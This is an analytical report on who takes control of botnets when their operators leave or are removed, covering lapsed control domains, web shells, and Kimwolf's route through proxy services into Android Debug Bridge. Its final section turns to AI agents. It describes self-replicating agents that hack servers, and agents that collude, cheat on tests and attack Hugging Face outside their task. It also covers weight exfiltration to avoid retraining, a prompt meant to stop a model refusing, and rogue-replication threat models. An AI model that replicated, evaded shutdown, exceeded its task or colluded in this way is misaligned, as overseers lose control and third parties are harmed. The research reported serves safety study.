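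The mistake shows how an outsider could have destroyed the botnet. KmsdBot's commands were unencrypted, and the bots did not check them for errors. Anyone who gained control of the server could have shut the botnet down with one mistyped command.

### The hidden owners of old web shells

watchTowr Labs spent roughly $800 in all on lapsed web-shell domains, and 4,000 or more hacked websites contacted them. One web shell accounted for more than 3,900 of those websites. It resembled a tool that Lazarus, a North Korean state group, had used in 2020, but watchTowr thought these victims were unlikely targets for Lazarus and that other hackers had reused the tool.

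The victims included universities in Thailand, China and South Korea, and government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria, among them Nigeria's Federal High Court. Most were Chinese, which watchTowr thought was probably because of the web shells it had happened to collect.

Most of the calls were requests for an invisible picture that the shell's author had added to the page and stored on his own domain. When an intruder opened the shell, the browser requested the picture and sent the author's server the name of the website the request came from. Older browsers sent the full address of the shell. One shell also sent its password, which gave the new owner of the domain everything needed to log in.

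Anyone who knew the address of some shells could get into them. The c99 shell checked a visitor's login against a name and password stored in its code, but it also let the visitor overwrite both with values in the web request. An outsider could therefore choose a new password and log in with it.

The picture loads only when someone opens the shell, so in most cases an intruder, or perhaps a puzzled administrator, was still using it. Unlike the Andromeda bots, then, the web servers were not orphaned. The people who wrote the shells had abandoned their hidden access to servers that others had broken into, and watchTowr bought that access but did not use it.

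Abandoned domains that have nothing to do with malware can give a new owner similar power, even over uninfected systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that watchTowr had earlier spent $20 on the former address of a directory of .mobi website owners. More than 135,000 systems were still consulting it, including government and university mail servers.

### Why are so few captures known?

Turla's use of Andromeda is the best-documented case of anyone buying a lapsed control domain and using the bots for their own purposes. Price can't be why there are so few such cases, since any criminal can afford $20 for a domain.

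Small profits explain some of it. Suppose a criminal had bought the Andromeda domains and put a cryptocurrency miner on 300 of the machines. Fiser and Oliveira's test computer earned 0.0005 Monero a day, or 5 cents at $100 a coin, so 300 like it would earn $15 a day. That would cover the cost of the domains in a few days, but it is only about $5,500 a year, and old office computers would earn less. A criminal who wants more can rent a service like Amadey, whose bots are newly infected.

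The same calculation gives a very different answer for PlugX. The 90,000 machines that contacted Sekoia's server each day would earn $4,500 a day. Even at a tenth of the speed, they would earn more than $160,000 a year, using an address that cost $7. Nobody is known to have done this, so small profits can't be the whole explanation.

Spies who take over a botnet can't choose whom its earlier operators infected. Microsoft wrote that the bots may not provide the information a spy wants, and that badly hidden criminal malware can trigger an alarm that exposes the spy too. It considered the method less useful against well-defended networks. Turla had hundreds of Andromeda bots to choose from and, as far as Mandiant could see, used only one.

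Researchers also register control domains before attackers can, and for a famous botnet this can prevent a takeover completely. The Conficker Working Group left little for anyone else to buy. This works less well against old, half-forgotten malware. Researchers had sinkholed some of Andromeda's control domains, but the spies still found at least three available to register. Defenders must also keep paying for the domains as long as any bots survive, which is why watchTowr handed its domains to the Shadowserver Foundation instead of letting them lapse again.

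Poor detection probably matters most. Mandiant found the Andromeda operation while investigating a break-in at one Ukrainian organisation, almost eight months after the registration in January, according to Axios' *Suspected Russian hackers repurpose old malware to target Ukraine* (2023). The spies had kept their servers offline most of the time and sent nothing suspicious to the other bots. Kopiluwak gave them away because researchers already associated it with Turla. If a criminal had installed a common password stealer instead, an analyst would have taken it for an ordinary Andromeda infection. Even after Microsoft found Turla on the Amadey bots, it could not tell whether Turla had bought or stolen them.

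Registration records rarely show why an owner wants an old domain. Someone still pays to renew the original domain of r57shell, another old web shell. watchTowr found that the owner was supposedly an advertising agency, but did not establish why the agency wanted the domain.

Checking old control domains one malware family at a time would give a better idea of how many thieves have been missed. When Mandiant reviewed other domains used by Andromeda, it found that several had new owners. It concluded with high confidence that the same spies held one of these, anam0rph.su, though it had never seen them use the domain.

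## 2021 to 2026: Who took the devices when police removed the operators

Between 2021 and 2026, police and technology companies removed the operators of several large botnets. In some cases they also deleted the malware from victims' machines, and in others they seized only the servers. Researchers can compare the infected machines before and after a police operation because its date is known, whereas a thief who buys a lapsed control domain can go unnoticed for months.

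### Emotet's return through another gang's bots

Emotet infected Windows computers through spam email, and its operators sold other gangs access to those computers. In January 2021 police in several countries took over Emotet's servers and sent the infected computers a replacement program that would remove Emotet on 25 April.

In November 2021 researchers noticed that computers infected with TrickBot, another gang's malware, were downloading a new version of Emotet. For years it had been Emotet that installed TrickBot. The people who revived Emotet did not need to start with a spam campaign, because TrickBot could install Emotet on computers it had already infected.

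The police program removed only Emotet, so a computer with both infections in January could still have had TrickBot in May. It is unclear how many of the computers that received the new Emotet had been infected with the old one.

### RapperBot's 95,000 devices

RapperBot's operators sold attacks that flooded targets with junk traffic from hacked video recorders and routers. On 6 August 2025 American investigators searched the home of the alleged administrator, a 22-year-old man in Oregon, and took control of the botnet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, private companies had reported no RapperBot attacks since then. The Department estimated that the botnet had roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices, but did not mention deleting the malware from them or fixing the flaws that had let it in.

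The next month The Wall Street Journal reported that the takedown had freed nearly 95,000 devices and that Aisuru, a rival botnet, had taken over more than a quarter of them. "It became a race to take them over as fast as possible," said Damian Menscher, a Google security engineer, in Cryptopolitan's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* (2025), which relays the Journal's report.

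Cryptopolitan also wrote that the FBI had cleaned the devices. The Justice Department credits an investigative service of the Defense Department and describes no cleaning. The devices could have lost the malware without being cleaned. If restarting a device erased RapperBot, as it does Mirai, the old operator could no longer reinfect the device afterward.

Clubic reported that, by Lumen's count, the number of bots contacting Aisuru's servers rose within days in September 2025 from about 50,000 a day to nearly 200,000. The two reports describe the same botnet in the same weeks, but the freed devices can explain only a small part of the rise.

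The Journal's figure of 95,000 devices is the top of the Justice Department's range, which starts at 65,000. A quarter of RapperBot would therefore be about 16,000 to 24,000 devices, or 11 to 16 percent of the roughly 150,000 bots Aisuru gained. Even if Aisuru had taken every RapperBot device, at least 55,000 of its new bots would have come from somewhere else. RapperBot's share may be smaller still, because *Botnets Never Die*, by XLab, the research team of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, gives the botnet's size in 2025 only as more than 50,000 bots.

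The sizes of the floods lead to a similar answer. RapperBot's attacks commonly reached two to three terabits (trillion bits) per second, or 21 to 46 megabits per second from each of its 65,000 to 95,000 devices. At the higher rate, 24,000 captured devices would have added about 1.1 terabits per second to Aisuru's floods, whose record in September was 29.7 terabits per second.

Some of the new bots may have been early members of Kimwolf, a botnet for Android devices that Aisuru's operators were building at the time. The two botnets still shared servers in early October, when Lumen's researchers downloaded malware twice in one day from the same machine. The first file connected to Aisuru's servers. The second, downloaded eight hours later, connected to a new domain that turned out to be Kimwolf's.

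The seizure may also have helped Aisuru by removing RapperBot as a competitor for every vulnerable device that restarted, including those RapperBot had never controlled. Chris Formosa, a Lumen researcher who had followed Aisuru for more than a year, said the loss of RapperBot and its alleged leader had paved the way for Aisuru and Kimwolf to reach full strength, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*.

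### Getting behind the home router

Mirai and its descendants find devices by scanning the open internet, so they miss anything behind a home router that blocks incoming connections. Kimwolf's operators reached those devices by renting access to the home networks they were on.

A residential proxy service sells access to other people's home internet connections. Software on a phone or television box forwards a customer's request to a website and sends back the response, so the request appears to come from the home's IP address instead of the customer's. Some people agree to this for payment, but manufacturers and app makers also install the software without telling the owners.

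Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by a company that tracks proxy services, describes how Kimwolf's operators turned these services against the devices that ran them:

1. The operators sent a request through a proxy service, as any customer could.
2. The request asked for an address inside the home, such as the one a device uses to refer to itself. The operators also used domain names that led to such addresses, which could get past a filter that looked only for the numbers.
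3. They connected to the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets software developers run commands on an Android device. Many cheap television boxes leave it open and ask for no password.
4. A single command made the box download Kimwolf and run it.

One script that Synthient captured on 1 December 2025 moved the Debug Bridge to port 12108. A rival searching only the usual port, 5555, would no longer have found the box, but Kimwolf's operators searched both ports.

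Kimwolf's main target was IPIDEA, a very large Chinese-run proxy service that allowed requests to every port. Synthient found that 67 percent of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands from anyone, and it counted about six million vulnerable addresses. Kimwolf infected such devices within minutes of their joining the pool.

Synthient bought several of the commonly infected box models and found proxy software already running on them, so the boxes had a hidden controller before Kimwolf infected them. Kimwolf's operators had little reason to remove that software, because they got in through the proxy service.

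### How large was it?

Kimwolf began growing quickly in early October 2025. Lumen told The Hacker News that the number of new bots rose by 300 percent in a week and that the total reached 800,000 by the middle of the month. Nearly all the bots in that surge were for sale on a single proxy service.

By the start of January 2026, Synthient was confident that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices. It saw about 12 million internet addresses a week, about six per device. Akamai estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf together had one to four million devices. People in the operators' circle claimed 3.5 million in a New Year sketch posted online. That figure is within Akamai's range, but they were boasting.

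The same people probably ran both botnets. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that XLab saw one internet address distributing both kinds of malware on 8 December. But Aisuru may have changed operators before then. A Brazilian man who admitted helping to market it in late 2024 told Krebs that rivals had since taken it over. He had a reason to say so, because the police were interested in whoever launched the record floods of late 2025.

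### A new server within hours

Lumen, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, began null-routing Kimwolf's servers in October 2025, meaning it dropped everything sent to their addresses. The operators were back within hours each time, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. After one block, they pointed the same domain name at another address belonging to the same hosting company in Utah.

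Lumen had blocked more than 550 servers after four months and nearly 1,000 by March 2026. The operators could replace servers as fast as Lumen blocked them because the bots found their servers by name, so each block removed only one address.

Takedowns of Kimwolf's domains disrupted the botnet twice in December. The operators responded with a new version, which Unit 42 found on 3 February 2026. It looks up its control server's address in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on a public blockchain, where no domain registrar can cancel an entry. It can send the query through any of five public gateways. If that fails, it uses a hidden address on Tor, a network that hides the location of its servers.

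Version 7 also lacks the code that earlier versions used to find and break into other devices. Unit 42 concluded that separate loaders now did this. Like an ordinary Mirai botnet, Kimwolf therefore needed someone to run the loaders to replace the devices it lost.

Proxy providers could also slow it by closing the route into the home. Synthient warned 11 of them on 17 December, and on 28 December IPIDEA blocked requests to local networks and to a long list of ports, including 5555 and 12108. This protected millions of boxes without any change to the boxes themselves. But other services were slower to act, and two more botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, were soon using the same method to take over the same kind of device.

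### The BADBOX 2.0 control panel

BADBOX 2.0 may have given Kimwolf's operators another way to reach television boxes. It is a botnet of over ten million Android devices, many of them infected before sale, which its own operators used for advertising fraud. Google gave that figure in a lawsuit it filed in July 2025 against 25 unidentified people. BADBOX 2.0 is the successor to the original BADBOX and was discovered after a disruption of that botnet in 2024.

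In January 2026 a former close associate of Dort and Snow, two people thought to run Kimwolf, gave Brian Krebs a screenshot of what appeared to be the BADBOX 2.0 control panel. It listed seven authorised users. The source said the logged-in user, "ABCD", was Dort, who had somehow added himself to the list.

Krebs doubted the story at first and investigated the other six accounts through their email addresses (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). One address was a contact for companies whose websites HUMAN Security had tied to BADBOX 2.0 in March 2025. A second address led, through a reused password, to the person who first registered another domain on HUMAN's list. The remaining four accounts had no apparent connection to those companies.

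This makes a forgery less likely. A forger could have found the domains in HUMAN's report, but would have needed leaked passwords and old registration records to choose email addresses that led back to them. It does not show that ABCD was Dort, how he got in or whether he ever sent the devices anything. Krebs had only the source's word for those claims, and the source had left the group's circle and may have fallen out with it. Krebs reported no device that received Kimwolf through the panel.

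If the source was right, the access was valuable because proxy services were closing the security hole that Kimwolf depended on, and anyone with an account on the panel could load Kimwolf directly onto BADBOX devices. The original operators would have kept their botnet, as the Pakistani spies did when Turla was inside their servers. Krebs sent the screenshot to the email addresses in it and expected the extra account to disappear soon afterwards.

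### The operation of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains, rented servers and other equipment used to control the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Canadian and German police acted against the operators at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the number of infected devices at more than three million.

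Kimwolf accounted for most of them, but newer botnets were growing fast. The Hacker News reported that Lumen saw an average of more than 150,000 JackSkid victims and more than 100,000 Mossad victims a day in the first two weeks of March. JackSkid reached 250,000 on 8 March. Lumen researcher Ryan English said that "multiple new botnets started to emulate the technique".

The Department said it aimed to cut the botnets' communications to prevent new infections and limit attacks. As with RapperBot, it did not mention cleaning the devices. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* reports that an affidavit lists servers rented from the hosting company DigitalOcean as Kimwolf control servers to be seized. Seizing those would not have removed version 7's entry in the Ethereum directory or its Tor address, so the operators may still have been able to reach bots running that version.

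Nobody announced an arrest that day. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on 20 May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States. He had earlier told Krebs that he had not used the name Dort since 2021 and that someone had broken into his old account and was impersonating him.

### Where did three million devices go?

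No published count tracks the devices after 19 March. An expert named Swift told SC Media that many would join new botnets because they were still vulnerable. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* makes the same point more firmly, describing new variants that reuse the same devices and remove rival malware. FastNetMon sells protection against traffic floods and gives no numbers for these devices, though its description fits the pattern of the previous ten years.

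Two months after the operation, StormWall, which also sells DDoS protection, found the situation in Russia almost unchanged, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). The United States was still the largest source of attack traffic and Brazil the second largest. This ranking is weak evidence that the operation had little effect, since it would also have stayed the same if every country had lost half its bots.

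The internet company Cloudflare has better data, though it counts attacks, not devices. It stopped 935 floods of more than one terabit per second in the first half of 2026. Its next report gives 805 for the second quarter alone, which leaves about 130 for the first if Cloudflare counted the same way in both reports. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter.

Cloudflare notes that this decline coincided with the police action early in the year, but the dates do not fit well. The operation took place 12 days before the end of the first quarter, and in the three months that followed the largest floods became about six times as common. Either the surviving operators could still launch them, or other people had built botnets of similar power. The Ottawa arrest, halfway through the second quarter, is closer in time to the decline, but attributing the decline to a single arrest is also a guess.

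Small attacks multiplied while giant ones became rarer. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network floods in the third quarter, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98 percent were below one gigabit per second. Traffic it classified as Mirai's peaked in August. This pattern could mean that many operators had divided up the devices a few once held, or just that more people had started renting cheap attacks.

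### The boxes that had several controllers

Many of these devices may not have been freed. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites*, published in mid-2026, reports that victims' devices often carry malware from several proxy networks at once. A television box that lost its connection to Kimwolf in March could have kept relaying traffic for another operator.

Lumen tracks more than 30 malicious proxy botnets, which together use close to 20 million addresses a day. Their operators sell one another's bots and mostly do not fight, so a service that loses its own bots can stay open by reselling a competitor's.

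Google disrupted IPIDEA in late January 2026, but it was running again within hours. It had about a third less traffic and a quarter fewer victims, and both stayed down for months. Lumen thinks IPIDEA's connections to at least four other large services helped it recover. It passed its former size in early July and later reached nearly ten million addresses a day.

Other disruptions did more lasting damage to the botnet than to the business. Dutch police took down the network behind a service called ASOCKS, and its operators had not rebuilt it by the time Lumen wrote. ASOCKS kept selling connections almost without interruption because its servers switched to other providers. The police had described a network of 17 million addresses, but Lumen had usually seen 100,000 to 200,000 victims. NSOCKS lost most of its supply when Lumen disrupted the Ngioweb botnet in 2024. It struggled for six months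 and survived by reselling bots from IPIDEA and NetNut. Ngioweb is now running again with a new formula for its domain names.

The dependence also harmed services that nobody had targeted. Popa, the botnet behind NetNut, lost about 15 percent of its victims when Google disrupted IPIDEA, and Popa never fully recovered. Jaguar, another Chinese-run network, shrank from February to May, probably because it had relied on IPIDEA to distribute its malware.

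### What cleaning and patching changed

The table sets these cases beside earlier ones in which someone changed the infected machines themselves.

| Case | Change to the machines | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom's routers, 2016 | The company patched the flaw | Infections in the affected European networks fell back within two weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police deleted the malware | A new version arrived through TrickBot about seven months later |
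| Mozi, 2023 | Someone with the signing key replaced the malware and blocked ports | About 12,500 bots a day remained in 2025 |
| RapperBot, 2025 | None in the official account | Aisuru took more than a quarter of the devices |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, 2026 | None in the official account | No published count of the devices |

Patching has the clearest record because it shuts out every attacker who uses the same flaw, whereas deleting the malware leaves the flaw open. If police delete the malware from 1,000 routers that still have their factory password, all 1,000 are immediately open to the next attacker. If police seize only the command server, malware like Mirai keeps blocking other attackers until each router restarts, so rivals take over the routers more slowly. Deleting malware without patching could therefore speed up a recapture.

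This did not apply to Emotet in the same way. Emotet infected computers when people opened attachments, so a rival could not find cleaned computers by scanning for an opening. Those computers were vulnerable because of the other malware already on them.

The cases are too different to show how much the method affected the outcome. Deutsche Telekom could patch its routers because it managed them. Police can control a botnet only through the commands its malware accepts, which may not include one to repair the flaw. The Windows computers that Emotet infected also had antivirus software and regular updates, which most video recorders lack.

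The Kimwolf boxes are harder to repair than any of these. Restarting a box would not remove some of the apps that carried Kimwolf, because they start up with the box. Even a box without Kimwolf may have left the factory with someone else's proxy software on it, and its maker may never issue an update. Synthient advised owners to wipe infected boxes or destroy them.

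## Whether the record carries over to AI agents that run without an operator

Bagle, Mirai and Kimwolf could do only what they were programmed to do. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to decide what to do next. Other software carries out those decisions by running commands, visiting websites or sending messages. A person starts the agent with a written instruction, called the prompt. If that person disappears, the agent may keep running, as an orphaned bot does, but it differs from a bot in several ways that affect who could end up controlling it.

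### What an agent can do that a bot can't

Conficker and Mozi apparently kept doing what they were built to do after their operators left, so new behaviour would have suggested that someone had captured them. New behaviour is much weaker evidence of capture in an AI agent, because an agent can start doing something new on its own.

An AI agent without an operator may also be able to pay its own running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent that acquires and spends enough to keep itself running without a human sponsor, and that can move or copy itself to other machines. Such an agent could renew its control domains before they lapse. Cryptocurrency would help, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats acquiring it as virtually the same as acquiring resources. But anyone who copies the secret key to the agent's wallet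 can take its funds.

An agent could change its defences without waiting for an update from its author. If it noticed that someone was imitating its messages, it could start signing them.

A bot that checks signatures will reject a forged command however it is worded, but a stranger may be able to persuade an AI agent to follow their instructions. The agent reads web pages, emails and files as text, the same form in which its own instructions arrive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2024 demonstration of a hostile prompt that spread by itself from one AI application to another.

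Finally, an agent needs access to a model. It can run a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, or send requests to an AI company through someone's account. Mirai fits on a security camera, but the largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | What would probably end it |
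|---|---|---|
| On an AI company's computers, through an account | The company or the account holder | A closed account |
| On a rented server, from copied weights | The hosting company | An unpaid bill |
| On a hacked server, from copied weights | The server's owner, or anyone else who breaks in | A clean-up or a rival |

### A botnet with an AI adviser

Criminals have already connected a language model to a botnet, but the operator stays in charge. *ToxNetV2*, published on 25 August 2026 by the malware-analysis software company Joe Security, describes a peer-to-peer botnet of Linux devices. The same program can run as an ordinary bot or as the controller, depending on whether it finds a particular saved file, and only the controller queries the model.

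The controller sends the model figures about the botnet and the state of its own machine, along with a prompt meant to stop it from refusing. The model, GLM-5.2, runs on a service belonging to the chip maker NVIDIA. The controller turns parts of the reply into proposed actions, such as running a command or writing a file, and queues them until the operator logs in and approves them. A few minor actions, such as keeping logs, don't need approval.

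The operator therefore still controls ToxNetV2. If NVIDIA closed the account, the operator would lose the model's advice, but the bots could still scan, spread and attack. However, a single command approves everything in the queue, so an operator who stopped reading it before approving would be letting the model run the controller.

### Copying itself to another machine

An agent that keeps running without its operator will probably have to move to another machine, because someone will eventually switch off the one it started on. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models for the skills this would take, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent across eleven such tests. By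 summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 percent.

The tests measure separate skills, often against simulated payment companies and cloud providers, and AISI does not claim that a model which passed them all could replicate in the real world. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. An agent would have to complete the stages in a row, so a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would give it only a 13 percent chance of completing all four (0.6⁴).

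In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, put the hacking and the copying together:

1. They gave a model one prompt and the address of a web server in which they had planted a security flaw.
2. The model had to find the flaw, use it to get a login and take control of the server.
3. It then had to copy over the weights, the software that runs the agent and the prompt.
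4. The attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But Claude was copying a Qwen model, because it has no access to its own weights.

The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a server in Canada and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next server. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

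Mirai and its relatives held steady because each infection caused about one more. To match that at a success rate of one in three, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would have to attack just over three servers before someone shut it down. It would probably have enough time, since making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

The researchers gave the model the address of each server, left a login where the model could find it, and used none of the usual defences. They think the main obstacle in practice would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which are still a small fraction of those on the internet, but they did not test whether the model could do this.

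### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a hacking test. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

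OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, and on 8 July some found they could leave messages there. About 1,200 used the main message board that resulted, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

The agents were easy to recruit. Some looked for others that had little of their budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own results. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. METR thinks they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in some situations.

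Anyone with access to the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Another agent then published a public key and began signing its messages. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. Conficker's developers had to build in a signature check before releasing the worm, but these agents set one up during an attack.

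The agents' signing scheme was weaker than Conficker's. Nobody vouched for the first key that an agent published, so a name belonged to whoever claimed it first. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even when a signature proved who had sent a request, an agent could still agree to a bad one.

The agents still depended on OpenAI to keep them running. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents probably stopped them, but it does not know what. All eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. One agent whose access token had expired decided to wait.

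Agents got further into OpenAI's systems over the following week. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model that powered about 95 percent of the attackers. The company had lost control of what the agents were doing but could still switch them off, so they were never ownerless in the way Conficker's bots were.

METR's reconstruction has limits because its investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of the long records, and they caught those agents making mistakes.

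### Could they hold out?

According to Air and colleagues, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat in 2024 and called it rogue replication. Air and colleagues describe a growing population of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down." *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls similar systems "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" and defines them as agents that nobody can shut down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if agents copy themselves and adapt, the copies best at evading detection, making money and resisting interference will replace the others, which is a reason to expect such agents to last.

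The botnet record gives some support to the view that AI agents could outlast their operators and resist takeover. The Mozi botnet was still spreading four years after its creators' arrest. Many takeovers depended on something the bots could not change, such as Torpig's formula for domain names or PlugX's server address. An AI agent that noticed the attack could change either.

The argument from selection requires copies that differ and pass on their differences, but every copy in the Palisade chain started with the same weights and prompt. An agent could use notes to pass on what it learned, but a chain of three copies is too short to show any improvement. Conficker, Hajime and Mozi made far more copies over many years, and researchers found no clear sign that any of them evolved.

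The agents would also need a reason to escape. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an agent may not need to want to escape, since those agents took many unauthorised actions just to get a better score.

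### Would someone take them?

Nobody seems to have argued in print that criminals would seize or evict such agents, but the history of cloud servers gives good reason to expect it. An A100, the GPU that ran Qwen3.6-27B, rents for $24 to $48 a day ($1 to $2 an hour), while an ordinary computer mines about 5 cents' worth of cryptocurrency a day by the earlier estimate. Gangs that fought hour by hour over ordinary servers would have far more reason to fight over servers with GPUs like this.

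A rival could evict an agent without understanding it, by deleting its files and using the GPU for something else. A random file name, which hid Kinsing from 8220, would do little to hide tens of gigabytes of weights and a busy GPU. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual GPU use among the signs that could reveal a replicating agent, but add that both are routine on machines used for AI work, which would suit the agent best.

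Taking over the agent would need a little more care. An attacker with full control of the server could read the agent's passwords, empty its wallet and rewrite its prompt. In the Palisade chain, each copy handed its prompt to the next, so a rewritten prompt would reach every later copy made from that server unless something checked it. A signature check would not help much on the captured server, because the attacker could remove it. Copies on other servers would keep the old prompt, so the attacker would have to capture them one at a time or persuade them.

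Persuading agents could take much less effort if they shared a message board. In July the agents themselves did the recruiting, but a criminal who could post on such a board might give orders to hundreds of agents without breaking into any of their machines. The criminal would then have the reach of a command-channel takeover, against security as weak as the Storm botnet's.

An agent could fight back by noticing a strange program, removing it and closing the hole it came through within minutes, whereas MyDoom's developers had to write and release a new variant to get around Netsky. The Palisade servers had no rival malware on them, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent or its rival would win.

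Some agents would have an owner from the start. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, treats such worms as weapons. Better security has made major worm attacks harder, so states have carried out the recent ones, and GovAI expects many others to try if AI lowers the skill required. The creator of such a worm could make it accept only signed commands, as Conficker did. But if its model also read web pages and emails, other people could still influence it through those.

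### Running out of money

AISI comes closest to arguing that most such agents would simply stop, though it judged only the models of 2025. It thought they were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, although they could often pass its tests.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic attempt to keep agents running. From late March 2026, the researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a monthly budget, and running out of money counted as death. The researchers removed standard settings that discourage an agent from trying to preserve itself.

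The researchers set the first agent to wake every five minutes. Each time, it read its notes, worked out its identity and went back to sleep. Dozens of these wake-ups, at a few cents each, used up most of a day's budget overnight, so the researchers lengthened the interval.

The agents then had trouble earning money. Their mass posts drew little response, and one reader called them "slop". Their attempts to make money online ran into blocks. Their first outside income was negligible, and the researchers kept subsidising them. People also had to open accounts for the agents and repair failures. Obtaining money was one of the stages that models handled best in AISI's simplified tests, so the tests may make it look easier than it is.

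An agent that had to rent its GPU would need to earn much more. If each hacked office computer earned 5 cents a day mining cryptocurrency, the agent would need 480 to 960 of them to rent one A100. An agent willing to steal bank logins might earn enough, as human criminals do, and an agent on a hacked server would pay no rent. Agents will also need less money if smaller models keep improving. Air and colleagues think Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough for a high-end consumer GPU.

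An agent could also run on somebody else's account. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March, which was for running publicly available models, and tools found with PCPJack collect keys for Anthropic and OpenAI. The METR theft let the attackers run a model at someone else's expense, but they did not take over an agent that was already running. An agent could use a stolen key only until the owner noticed and cancelled it.
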